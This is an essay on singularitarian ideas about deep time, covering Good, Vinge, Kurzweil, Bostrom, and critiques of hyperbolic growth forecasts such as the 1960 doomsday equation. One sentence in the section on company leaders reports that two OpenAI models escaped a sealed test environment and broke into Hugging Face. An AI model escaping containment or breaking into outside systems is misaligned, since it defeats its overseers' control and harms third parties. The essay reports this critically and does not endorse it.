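# Singularitarian thinking about deep time and the far future: its claims, its methods and its critics

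## What singularitarians say about the far future

Singularitarians expect machines to become more intelligent than people, and they think that what people do beforehand will affect how well it goes. Most of the public argument about them concerns the next few decades, particularly whether and how soon such machines will arrive and how dangerous they will be. But many singularitarian writers also describe deep time, meaning spans from tens of thousands of years to longer than the age of the universe. They have written, as non-fiction, that intelligence will fill the galaxy and use stars to power computation, and that minds will persist until the laws of physics make it impossible.

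Singularitarian claims about the far future centre on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it excels in only one field. A singularity is the hoped-for or feared point at which technical change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to control or predict. Singularitarians think a singularity is likely and that people should act now to make it go well.

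The meaning of "singularitarian" has shifted a little. Mark Plus, a writer in the Extropian circle of the early 1990s, coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, gave it an activist sense in his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000. The definition doesn't require optimism. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, but within months he was worrying that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent.

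### Three meanings of "singularity"

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the word to a mass readership, understands the singularity in terms of accelerating change. He argues that technology's power grows exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. The singularity, which he expected in 2045, is his name for the period when that growth becomes fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. He expected human-level machines earlier, in 2029. In his charts, the curve that ran through the twentieth century continues through 2045 without a break.

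In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different order. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. If the minds making the decisions are as far beyond ours as ours are beyond dogs', human forecasters cannot work through their reasoning in advance. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain.

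The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

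Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon and Good's intelligence explosion conflict with one another, though people often treat them as descriptions of one event. If Kurzweil can extend his curves through 2045 and predict what follows, Vinge is wrong that our models fail at that point. If Good is right about a feedback loop, progress should outpace Kurzweil's curves once the loop begins, and his extrapolation is too slow. An intelligence explosion might also have quite predictable results, and biology could bring about an event horizon without any self-improving machine.

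The meanings also call for different evidence. One can check a growth curve against data, and assess the case for an explosion by asking whether AI research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. It is much less clear what would count as evidence for a horizon, since that is a claim about forecasters' own limits.

### From Bernal to Bostrom

Singularitarian ideas about the far future are older than those about machines. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which people move into hollow globes some ten miles across, built in space from asteroid material. Some of them give up their bodies and live on as brains connected by apparatus. Bernal expected their descendants to stop stars from wasting their energy and run them as efficient heat engines. He thought intelligent management could prolong the life of the universe enormously.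 The book already includes galactic settlement and very long survival, but it has no thinking machines, and humanity's successors are altered humans.

The word "singularity" comes from a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is a second-hand report of one remark, and Vinge, who quoted it, noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. In 1965 Good described a machine with superhuman intellect, but he did not use the word "singularity".

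In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected computers to reach human-level power by 2010. He thought people would then transfer their minds into machines, and that machines would later leave their makers behind and spread beyond the Earth. He was content with this because he saw the machines as our children. Around the same time the Extropians, a largely Californian movement named after "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy, began to discuss life extension, mind uploading and space settlement as one programme, first in a magazine and then on a mailing list. Vinge's 1993 paper circulated widely online and gave such readers a name, "the singularity", for what they were waiting for.

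Yudkowsky acted on this expectation in 2000 by co-founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012.

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains the most complete cosmic history in the literature. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and in each a new medium carries the information that matters:

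1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neural activity.
4. Technology, with information in hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which the singularity begins.
6. The universe "wakes up": intelligence spreads outward from Earth and saturates matter and energy with computation.

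In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads at the speed of light, or faster if there is a way around that limit, which Kurzweil does not rule out. The scheme is persuasive partly because four of its epochs have already happened, but he classified those in retrospect. The progression from atoms to DNA to brains does not show that intelligence will spread through other galaxies, so that prediction needs a separate argument.

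Nick Bostrom has made more careful claims about the far future than anyone else in this line of thought. He came out of transhumanism, a broader movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many lives the reachable stars could support and asked what it means morally if we delay settling them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he kept the term "intelligence explosion" but avoided "singularity" almost entirely, because people had used it in too many senses and it had gained millenarian associations.

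### The chain of claims

Put together, the far-future view runs through five links:

1. Human-level machines: engineers build systems that match people across nearly all intellectual work.
2. An intelligence explosion: those systems improve their successors, each round making the next faster or larger, until superintelligence results.
3. Technological maturity: the superintelligence, or the civilisation that has it, comes to achieve nearly everything that physics permits and engineering can reach.
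4. Settlement of space: that civilisation spreads to other stars, and perhaps other galaxies, and puts their matter and energy to use.
5. Persistence: what it builds lasts for as long as physics allows.

Few authors assert all five claims. Good argued only for human-level machines and an intelligence explosion. Most of Yudkowsky's work is about the same two claims and the problem of making the resulting machines friendly. Many AI researchers and forecasters who take an explosion seriously have never published anything about other galaxies, and their position doesn't require them to. Moravec's claims extend to the settlement of space. Kurzweil asserts all five, although he expects a smooth curve of progress and a merger of humans with machines instead of Good's abrupt loop. Bostrom also discusses all five, but his statements about settlement and persistence are mostly conditional. He describes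 what a mature civilisation could do, and he thinks humanity may well destroy itself first.

Vinge defended the first two links and then said we could not see any further. Yet near the end of his paper, where he imagines our most extravagant hopes coming true, he allows for "a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". For that phrase he cites Freeman Dyson's 1979 paper on physics and biology in an open universe, and a book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. He took the persistence claim from physicists and included it as a hope, without arguing for it himself.

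Not all the links depend on one another. Bernal imagined interstellar settlement without thinking machines, so a failure of the explosion argument would not refute space settlement, but would remove the reason to expect it soon. Where the links do depend on each other, modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the five links a four in five chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). That is still high for such a large claim, but much lower than the tone of Kurzweil's sixth epoch would suggest.

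Writers in this field move from decades to trillions of years within a page, so the rounded astronomical figures below give a sense of scale.

| Span from now, or for comparison | What falls there | In lengths of recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045, with room to spare | 0.02 |
| 5,000 years | The length of recorded history | 1 |
| 100,000 years | Light crosses the disc of the Milky Way | 20 |
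| 1 billion years | A brightening Sun makes the Earth too hot for oceans | 200,000 |
| 5 billion years | The Sun begins to swell into a red giant | 1 million |
| 13.8 billion years | The present age of the universe | 2.8 million |
| 100 trillion years | The last ordinary stars burn out | 20 billion |

Nearly all dated singularitarian forecasts fall in the top row of the table. Claims about settlement start at around the third row, since under known physics no ship can cross the galaxy in less than 100,000 years as measured from Earth. Claims about persistence extend past the last row.

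### The puzzle of prediction past the horizon

If human forecasters must discard their models at the singularity, they should have nothing to say about the billion years after it. Vinge saw this problem in his own field, science fiction. He wrote that writers who had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead now felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. Asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he said he could offer only analogies. But he then wrote that post-singularity minds would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, and that pieces of a self would copy and merge.

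Kurzweil's position is more open to challenge because he describes much more of the future. The website that collects his writings reprints Vinge's paper as *What is the Singularity?* (1993), and the editor's introduction repeats the claim that no current model of reality is sufficient to predict what lies beyond the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that we cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole either, yet we still draw sound conclusions about what black holes are like.

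Ray Kurzweil's comparison between predicting life after the Singularity and reasoning about the inside of a black hole gives his predictions too little support. Physicists reason about the inside of a black hole using general relativity, which they have tested in many other places. Nobody has a tested theory of what superintelligent minds would want or choose, so Kurzweil's claim that "the universe wakes up" is a guess about motives as well as technology. It assumes that such minds would want to expand.

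Some of Vinge's early readers offered a more modest reply. Animals can predict humans in the few respects that matter to them without understanding what humans are thinking, and we might likewise predict a few simple things about our successors. This seems right, but it covers only coarse facts, not our successors' culture or purposes. The usual candidates for such facts are the ones that physics fixes, since even a superintelligence could not travel faster than light, and much of the far-future literature consists of attempts to work these out.

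The puzzle mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom and Good, because neither claimed that the future would be totally unpredictable. It applies to people who say that nothing past the singularity can be predicted and then describe what lies beyond it, including some who now run companies.

### The language of company leaders, 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opens his June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge used the image of a horizon to mean that the future beyond it can't be predicted, but Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. His singularity "happens bit by bit", on "one smooth curve", as Kurzweil's does. He also claims to see the beginnings of Good's intelligence explosion in researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research. He grants that this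 is different from a system rewriting its own code, but calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Altman says very little about deep time in the essay. He mentions the start of space colonisation once, as a "maybe" for around 2035, in the same sentence as a solution to high-energy physics. He looks furthest ahead, a thousand years, when he wonders about jobs.

A year later, Sam Altman was blunter, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, date the remark to July 25, 2026, and dispute it. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put Altman's claim to Brian Jackson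 of the Info-Tech Research Group, who rejected it. Jackson said that the models were pursuing a goal set by humans and that OpenAI was able to shut them down, whereas a singularity would need machines that choose their own goals and sustain themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that if the transformation begins while daily life looks normal, people can count any new capability as a sign that it has arrived. This objection seems more damaging than Jackson's.

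Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by placing humanity at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". He repeated the image at Stanford, saying that we would recognise the foothills as such in ten years (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", as Axios noted that August in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Axios also pointed out that full self-improvement had not happened, since humans still chose the research goals and checked the results.

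None of these remarks commits the speaker to anything beyond an intelligence explosion, but Elon Musk goes further. Early in 2026 he announced that "we have entered the Singularity". Electrek (2026), a trade site critical of him, compared this with his earlier forecasts of human-level AI, first by 2025 and then by 2026. In February his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed his AI company, xAI. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the purpose was "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". Universe Today quoted him describing a planned constellation of a million computing satellites as a first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the sun’s full power".

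The phrase alludes to a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Reaching Type II would require something like a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around the star that captures most of its light. The glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, has an entry for "Kardashev Type II". In the summary, SpaceX says it foresees a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that ultimately reaches that status.

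This is about settling space, with a hint of persistence, and it comes from a company that was raising money based on its plans. It shows how far the vocabulary has spread since the Extropian mailing list, but it is very little evidence that any of this will happen.

SpaceX's own figures give a sense of the gap between its planned hardware and the Sun's output. Its web page *STARMIND* lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts for its first AI satellite. A million of those would use 120 gigawatts, while the Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some three thousand trillion times as much. The time needed to close that gap depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. SpaceX's prospectus gives a long-term goal of manufacturing one terawatt of computing hardware a year. At that steady rate, and if nothing ever wore out, matching the Sun's output would take about 380 trillion years,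 long after the last stars in the table above had died. If the installed total instead began at one terawatt and doubled every year, it would take less than fifty years.

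## Extending growth curves to a singularity

Much of the evidence for a singularity depends heavily on assumptions about growth, as do the estimates of how long SpaceX would need to match the Sun's output. Forecasters fit a curve to the past and extend it to predict what comes next. The most dramatic forecasts use a curve that eventually grows faster than any exponential.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

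A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. It can become enormous, but it is still finite on any date you care to name. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case the percentage is proportional to size, so doubling the size doubles the percentage and quadruples the absolute increase. Absolute growth is then proportional to the square of size. If N is the size, N₀ its starting value, t the time and c a constant, two lines of algebra give the result:

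dN/dt = cN², and therefore d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −c

1/N = 1/N₀ − ct, which reaches zero when t = 1/(cN₀)

If a quantity N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. A quantity that starts out growing at 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years for ever if its growth is exponential. If its growth is hyperbolic, it becomes infinite in year 100, and each doubling takes half the time remaining until then, so it doubles by year 50, again by year 75 and again halfway through year 88.

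No population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic fit has to fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. What growth pattern replaces it is an open question. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) adds that the infinity disappears if one calculates growth in discrete steps, as real generations would require. Each step adds a finite number to a finite total, so the result may become absurdly large but never infinite.

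### The doomsday equation of 1960

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns people, not machines. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born cyberneticist at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. They thought humans might be an exception. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and might grow faster as a result. To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and fitted this curve:

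N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola derived above. The estimates typically deviated from it by about 7 per cent. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and the paper's full title named Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.

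The paper is partly a joke. Extended backwards, the curve puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But its authors defended the mathematics seriously, and for a while the data supported their formula. The table compares the formula with rounded modern estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
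|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For New Year's Day 2026 the formula gives just over 200 billion people.

### Why the fit lasted and why it failed

The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), writes that the equation predicted population better than most demographers did through the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still slightly ahead of the equation in 1994. The two accounts hardly disagree, since the equation gives a crossing at about 1994.

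The growth columns make the formula's success look less impressive. In the 1960s population grew faster than the formula required and built up a lead. Its growth rate peaked that decade and was below the formula's from the mid-1970s, so the lead disappeared over the next two decades. As late as 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The 1990 total was nearly right because the actual population curve was about to cross the formula's steeper one.

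In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a better mechanism than coalitions, and it helps explain why they crossed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) illustrates it with a simple case. Suppose technology sets the number of people the world can feed, and population always rises to that limit. If population goes from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have become about ten times as productive. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, so technology now improves at ten times the percentage rate. Ten times the rate on ten times the base gives a hundred times the absolute growth, so absolute growth is proportional to the square of population size.

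An obvious objection is that the world was not one society for most of this period. The few thousand people of Tasmania neither contributed to Eurasian inventions nor benefited from them. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, through which the plough, the wheel and iron-working spread. Their answer seems good enough for a rough model.

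The more serious weakness is that the loop works only if every gain in output leads to population growth. This stopped in the twentieth century, when richer societies began to have fewer children, so more technology no longer led to more inventors. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual causes: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities.

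The forecast had critics from the beginning. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. The equation did prove unreliable, but not as quickly as he predicted.

When 13 November 2026 arrived, news outlets mostly treated it as a curiosity. *End of the World Today?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relayed ABC News interviews with the economist Javier Birchenall and the demographer Peter McDonald. Birchenall took the 1960 paper as a provocative warning, not a literal prophecy, and McDonald said fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead. *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here’s why* (Cuthbertson, 2026) noted that economists now worry about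 too few births and that AI has joined the list of possible catastrophes.

MacEachern's explanation was that the world did what the authors had recommended. They had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold families to just over two children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The explanation fits the outcome, but most of the causes that IBTimes UK lists are changes in how people live, which needed no central control. The curve failed because it left out a change in behaviour.

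### How much the date depends on the curve

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought the date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Later fits give less reason for confidence. Korotayev and Malkov fitted a simple hyperbola to population from year 1 to 1973. It accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation and reached infinity in 2014. A steeper curve, with the square of the remaining time in the denominator, fitted the same data almost as well, accounting for 99.6 per cent of the variation, but reached infinity half a century later, in 2065.

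Korotayev and Malkov then fitted a steeper curve to world economic output, using the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates. The curve accounted for 99.86 per cent of the variation and put the economic doomsday on Saturday 23 July 2005. For the year 2000 it gives an economy of about 560 trillion dollars at 1990 prices, roughly fifteen times the actual figure. They offered the date as a curiosity, but it is a useful warning about relying on a close fit. When a series rises slowly for centuries and then very fast, its last few points dominate the fit, and almost any accelerating curve with adjustable constants will account for more than 99 per cent of the variation. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* concludes that the statistical error makes a reliable singularity date almost impossible to estimate. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports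 that later researchers found exponents anywhere from 0.7 to 1 as more population data came in.

Human population growth may not have followed a single curve. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three stretches of hyperbolic growth separated by transitions, with the latest transition beginning in 1950. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds ordinary exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, then a slow acceleration, then a shift around 1700 to growth about four times as fast. He attributes this shift to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From about 1700 to 2000, the data follow a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030.

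If the constants change when society reorganises itself, extrapolating a growth curve means assuming that society won't reorganise itself again. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a different reason for similar caution. It derives the 1960 hyperbola from a more general feedback equation, as an approximation that is good only while the feedback is weak. The forecast relies on this approximation near the singular date, where the feedback is strong and the approximation fails.

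Hyperbolic population growth must end, but what follows is harder to predict. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that slows before the hyperbola would reach infinity and peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. Current estimates are already around 8.3 billion, though the World Bank series he fitted runs slightly lower. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

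### From people to output

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander connected the 1960 equation with the singularity in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio. He credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander argued that the world was heading for a singularity until about 1960, when wealth stopped producing more people. If machines could do research, in his view, money could buy more researchers without anyone having to raise children, and the feedback loop between wealth and research would resume.

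The best reason to take the old curves seriously after their failure is that they may record a feedback loop that has lost one part, for which AI might supply a substitute. But the curves can't show that it will. That depends on how adding machine researchers affects AI research, and medieval population figures are not evidence about that.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to model the long record of output. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of gross world product back to 10,000 BCE. In his equation, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as in hyperbolic growth, but random shocks also push output up or down at every moment. Running the equation many times therefore produces a range of dates for infinite output instead of a single date. The median was 2047. This is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the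 agreement means little because the dates in the last section varied so much with the choice of curve.

Roodman didn't believe in infinite output either. He took the result as a sign that his model omitted something, and he tried a version in which the economy uses up a natural resource. In that version, explosive growth can turn into collapse. He concluded that the world economy looks unstable over long periods, so a smooth continuation of today's growth shouldn't be the default assumption. He also acknowledged that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted.

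The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel objected in 2020 that the early figures are too poor to support this inference. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economic historians largely reconstruct it from guesses about population and an assumed income near subsistence. The output series is therefore not independent of the population series. Garfinkel thought the evidence fitted a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution about as well as a steady acceleration. If there was only a one-off jump, I. J. Good's feedback loop would still be possible, but history would give less support for expecting it.

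The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own exponential growth rate. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The first transition multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and the second by about 60. If a third transition multiplied it by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson said the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode this fast might appear within a century.

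The pattern is weak evidence because it consists of only two transitions. But Hanson's model has two advantages over the hyperbolas. It doesn't produce an infinity, and it is consistent with a long spell of steady growth, such as the industrial economies have had. However, it contains no mechanism for the transitions. Steady growth within a mode doesn't indicate when the next mode will start, and Hanson had to look outside the model for a possible trigger, chiefly to the copying of human minds into software.

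### Kurzweil's law and his charts

Kurzweil uses growth curves more ambitiously than any of these authors, applying them to all of evolution. According to his law of accelerating returns, set out in a 2001 essay, each stage of evolution helps to produce the next, as does each generation of technology. DNA made brains possible, brains made tools, and engineers now use computers to design computers. He adds that success attracts resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. By his figures, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

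His date of 2045 is when he projected that the machine intelligence people create would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He chose that threshold on a continuing exponential curve, which never reaches infinity, so a different threshold would have given a different year.

The milestone charts are meant to show that the acceleration goes back to the beginning of life. Kurzweil plotted events such as the origin of life, the first multicellular animals, the invention of writing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line that slopes down towards the present, as the gaps shrink from billions of years to a decade or two.

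Much of that line could come from the way people make lists. Suppose someone remembers one important event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250 and so on, because recent events are better documented and more familiar. The gap after each event is then half its age, and the chart will be perfectly straight. It will also lead to a singularity on the day the list was made, so a scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have put the singularity in 1500. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related point in 2006. He wrote that the singularity is "always near" because the steep part of an exponential curve seems to be just ahead wherever you stand on it.

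Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, most of whom were not arguing for a singularity. This addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but not the bias that all the list-makers share, because they all know more about the recent past and will therefore agree with each other. The charts do show an acceleration on a scale that nobody disputes, since life spent billions of years as single cells and writing is only about 5,000 years old. But the forecast depends on the last few points, where the bias is worst.

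Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had gathered most of those lists himself but drew the opposite conclusion from them. In a 2002 paper he fitted an S-curve, which starts like an exponential, reaches a point of fastest growth and then levels off. He estimated that change had already reached its fastest rate and would slow from then on. He later argued that the singularity was a myth that came from mistaking the lower half of an S-curve for an endless exponential.

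Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one levels off another takes over, so the overall trend continues. Computing is his best case, because the trend in price and performance continued as it moved from electromechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The argument is good for computing but weaker as a general law. Four transitions don't guarantee a fifth, and many technologies have levelled off without a successor, as with airliners, which are not much faster than they were in 1970.

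Modis's fit has its own problems. He noted that it would put us about halfway through the lifetime of the universe, but a list of milestones is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Before an S-curve bends, its data also look almost the same as an exponential's, so the fit can't reliably show where the bend will be.

Both men also depend on a quantity that nobody has defined. Modis measured complexity by the spacing of milestones, assuming that each was equally important, but nobody can say whether the Cambrian explosion was as important as the personal computer. Nor can anyone say what "20,000 years of progress" would contain. Computing power can be measured in calculations per second, but using it to measure the pace of change in general requires assuming that other parts of life change as quickly as computing does.

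### Has progress outside computing slowed?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technology as a whole is advancing ever faster in "Singular Simplicity", a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Nordmann, born in 1956, granted that computing power had doubled every 18 to 24 months in his lifetime. But he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. He saw moon landings that led to little, and medical advances that made a difference mostly at the end of life. He also suspected that large collaborations across disciplines weaken scepticism, because each expert has to trust claims from fields they can't judge. *What Singularity?*, from the Foresight Institute,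 a group that promotes nanotechnology, quotes the article at length and replies to it.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon estimated that American productivity, after allowing for changes in labour and capital, grew by almost 2 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by well under 1 per cent a year for most of the period since.

Foresight Institute largely concedes the point about daily life. It replies that opposition and scare stories held back technologies that have to reach consumers, such as nuclear power, while science kept advancing out of public view. It argues that this built up a stock of unused knowledge, so a more welcoming culture could see huge advances almost overnight. Two of its examples of that science are weak. Physicists had a workable quantum electrodynamics by about 1950, before Nordmann was born, and nobody has yet mapped the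 human brain in full detail. The stock of unused knowledge may exist, but the claim is hard to test because slow progress would count as evidence for it.

Nordmann's case seriously weakens Kurzweil's general law, which requires acceleration in nearly every field, but it weakens Good's argument less. An intelligence explosion needs rapid progress only in AI research, and Nordmann exempted computing from his complaint. The example of his grandmother's century would matter to Good's argument if explosive progress in machine intelligence still had to pass through laboratories, factories and hospitals at the usual speed.

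### Two per cent for 8,200 years

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that even growth of about 2 per cent a year, which someone unconvinced by these curves might expect to continue, is impossible over any long period. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so people would have to get several times the value of today's entire world economy out of each one.

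One can object that economic value isn't made of atoms. A song or a medical discovery can be worth more than the matter that stores it, and perhaps future minds will enjoy things we can't price. This raises the limit, but growth at a constant percentage soon reaches any fixed limit. If each atom could somehow yield a billion times more value than Karnofsky's limit allows, 2 per cent growth would use up the difference in about a thousand years.

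By this calculation, growth can't continue forever, and the growth rate that people today regard as normal must be a brief episode, since 8,200 years is less than twice the length of recorded history. Karnofsky used this to argue that people shouldn't dismiss a possible future merely because it is strange.

But the argument gives little indication of when growth will change or in which direction. Growth could fade over several centuries as populations shrink and ideas get harder to find, or it could end in a collapse. If it sped up to one doubling a month, which is within Hanson's range for the next growth mode, the economy would complete all 234 doublings in less than twenty years, far too soon for anyone to have reached more than the nearest stars. Explosive growth would therefore have to be short. Whether it happens at all depends on whether machines can replace the missing inventors in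 Kremer's loop.

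## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the evidence on it

Machines that could do research might replace Kremer's missing inventors very quickly, because a company can copy software in minutes and buy more computers to run the copies. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which these machines also keep building better ones.

An intelligence explosion matters to claims about deep time mainly because it might bring about technological maturity within decades, which could take thousands of years at the speed of human research. If it did, people alive now could influence what a mature civilisation does, which is why singularitarians treat the far future as urgent.

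### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

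Good's definition of the machine implies superior design ability, but that ability doesn't guarantee an explosion. The machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, or take a century to design it. The next improvement might also be harder to find than the last.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to fill this gap. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, which would exceed the cleverest human by as wide a margin as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

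1. People will build AI, within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Chalmers qualified each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". By defeaters he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

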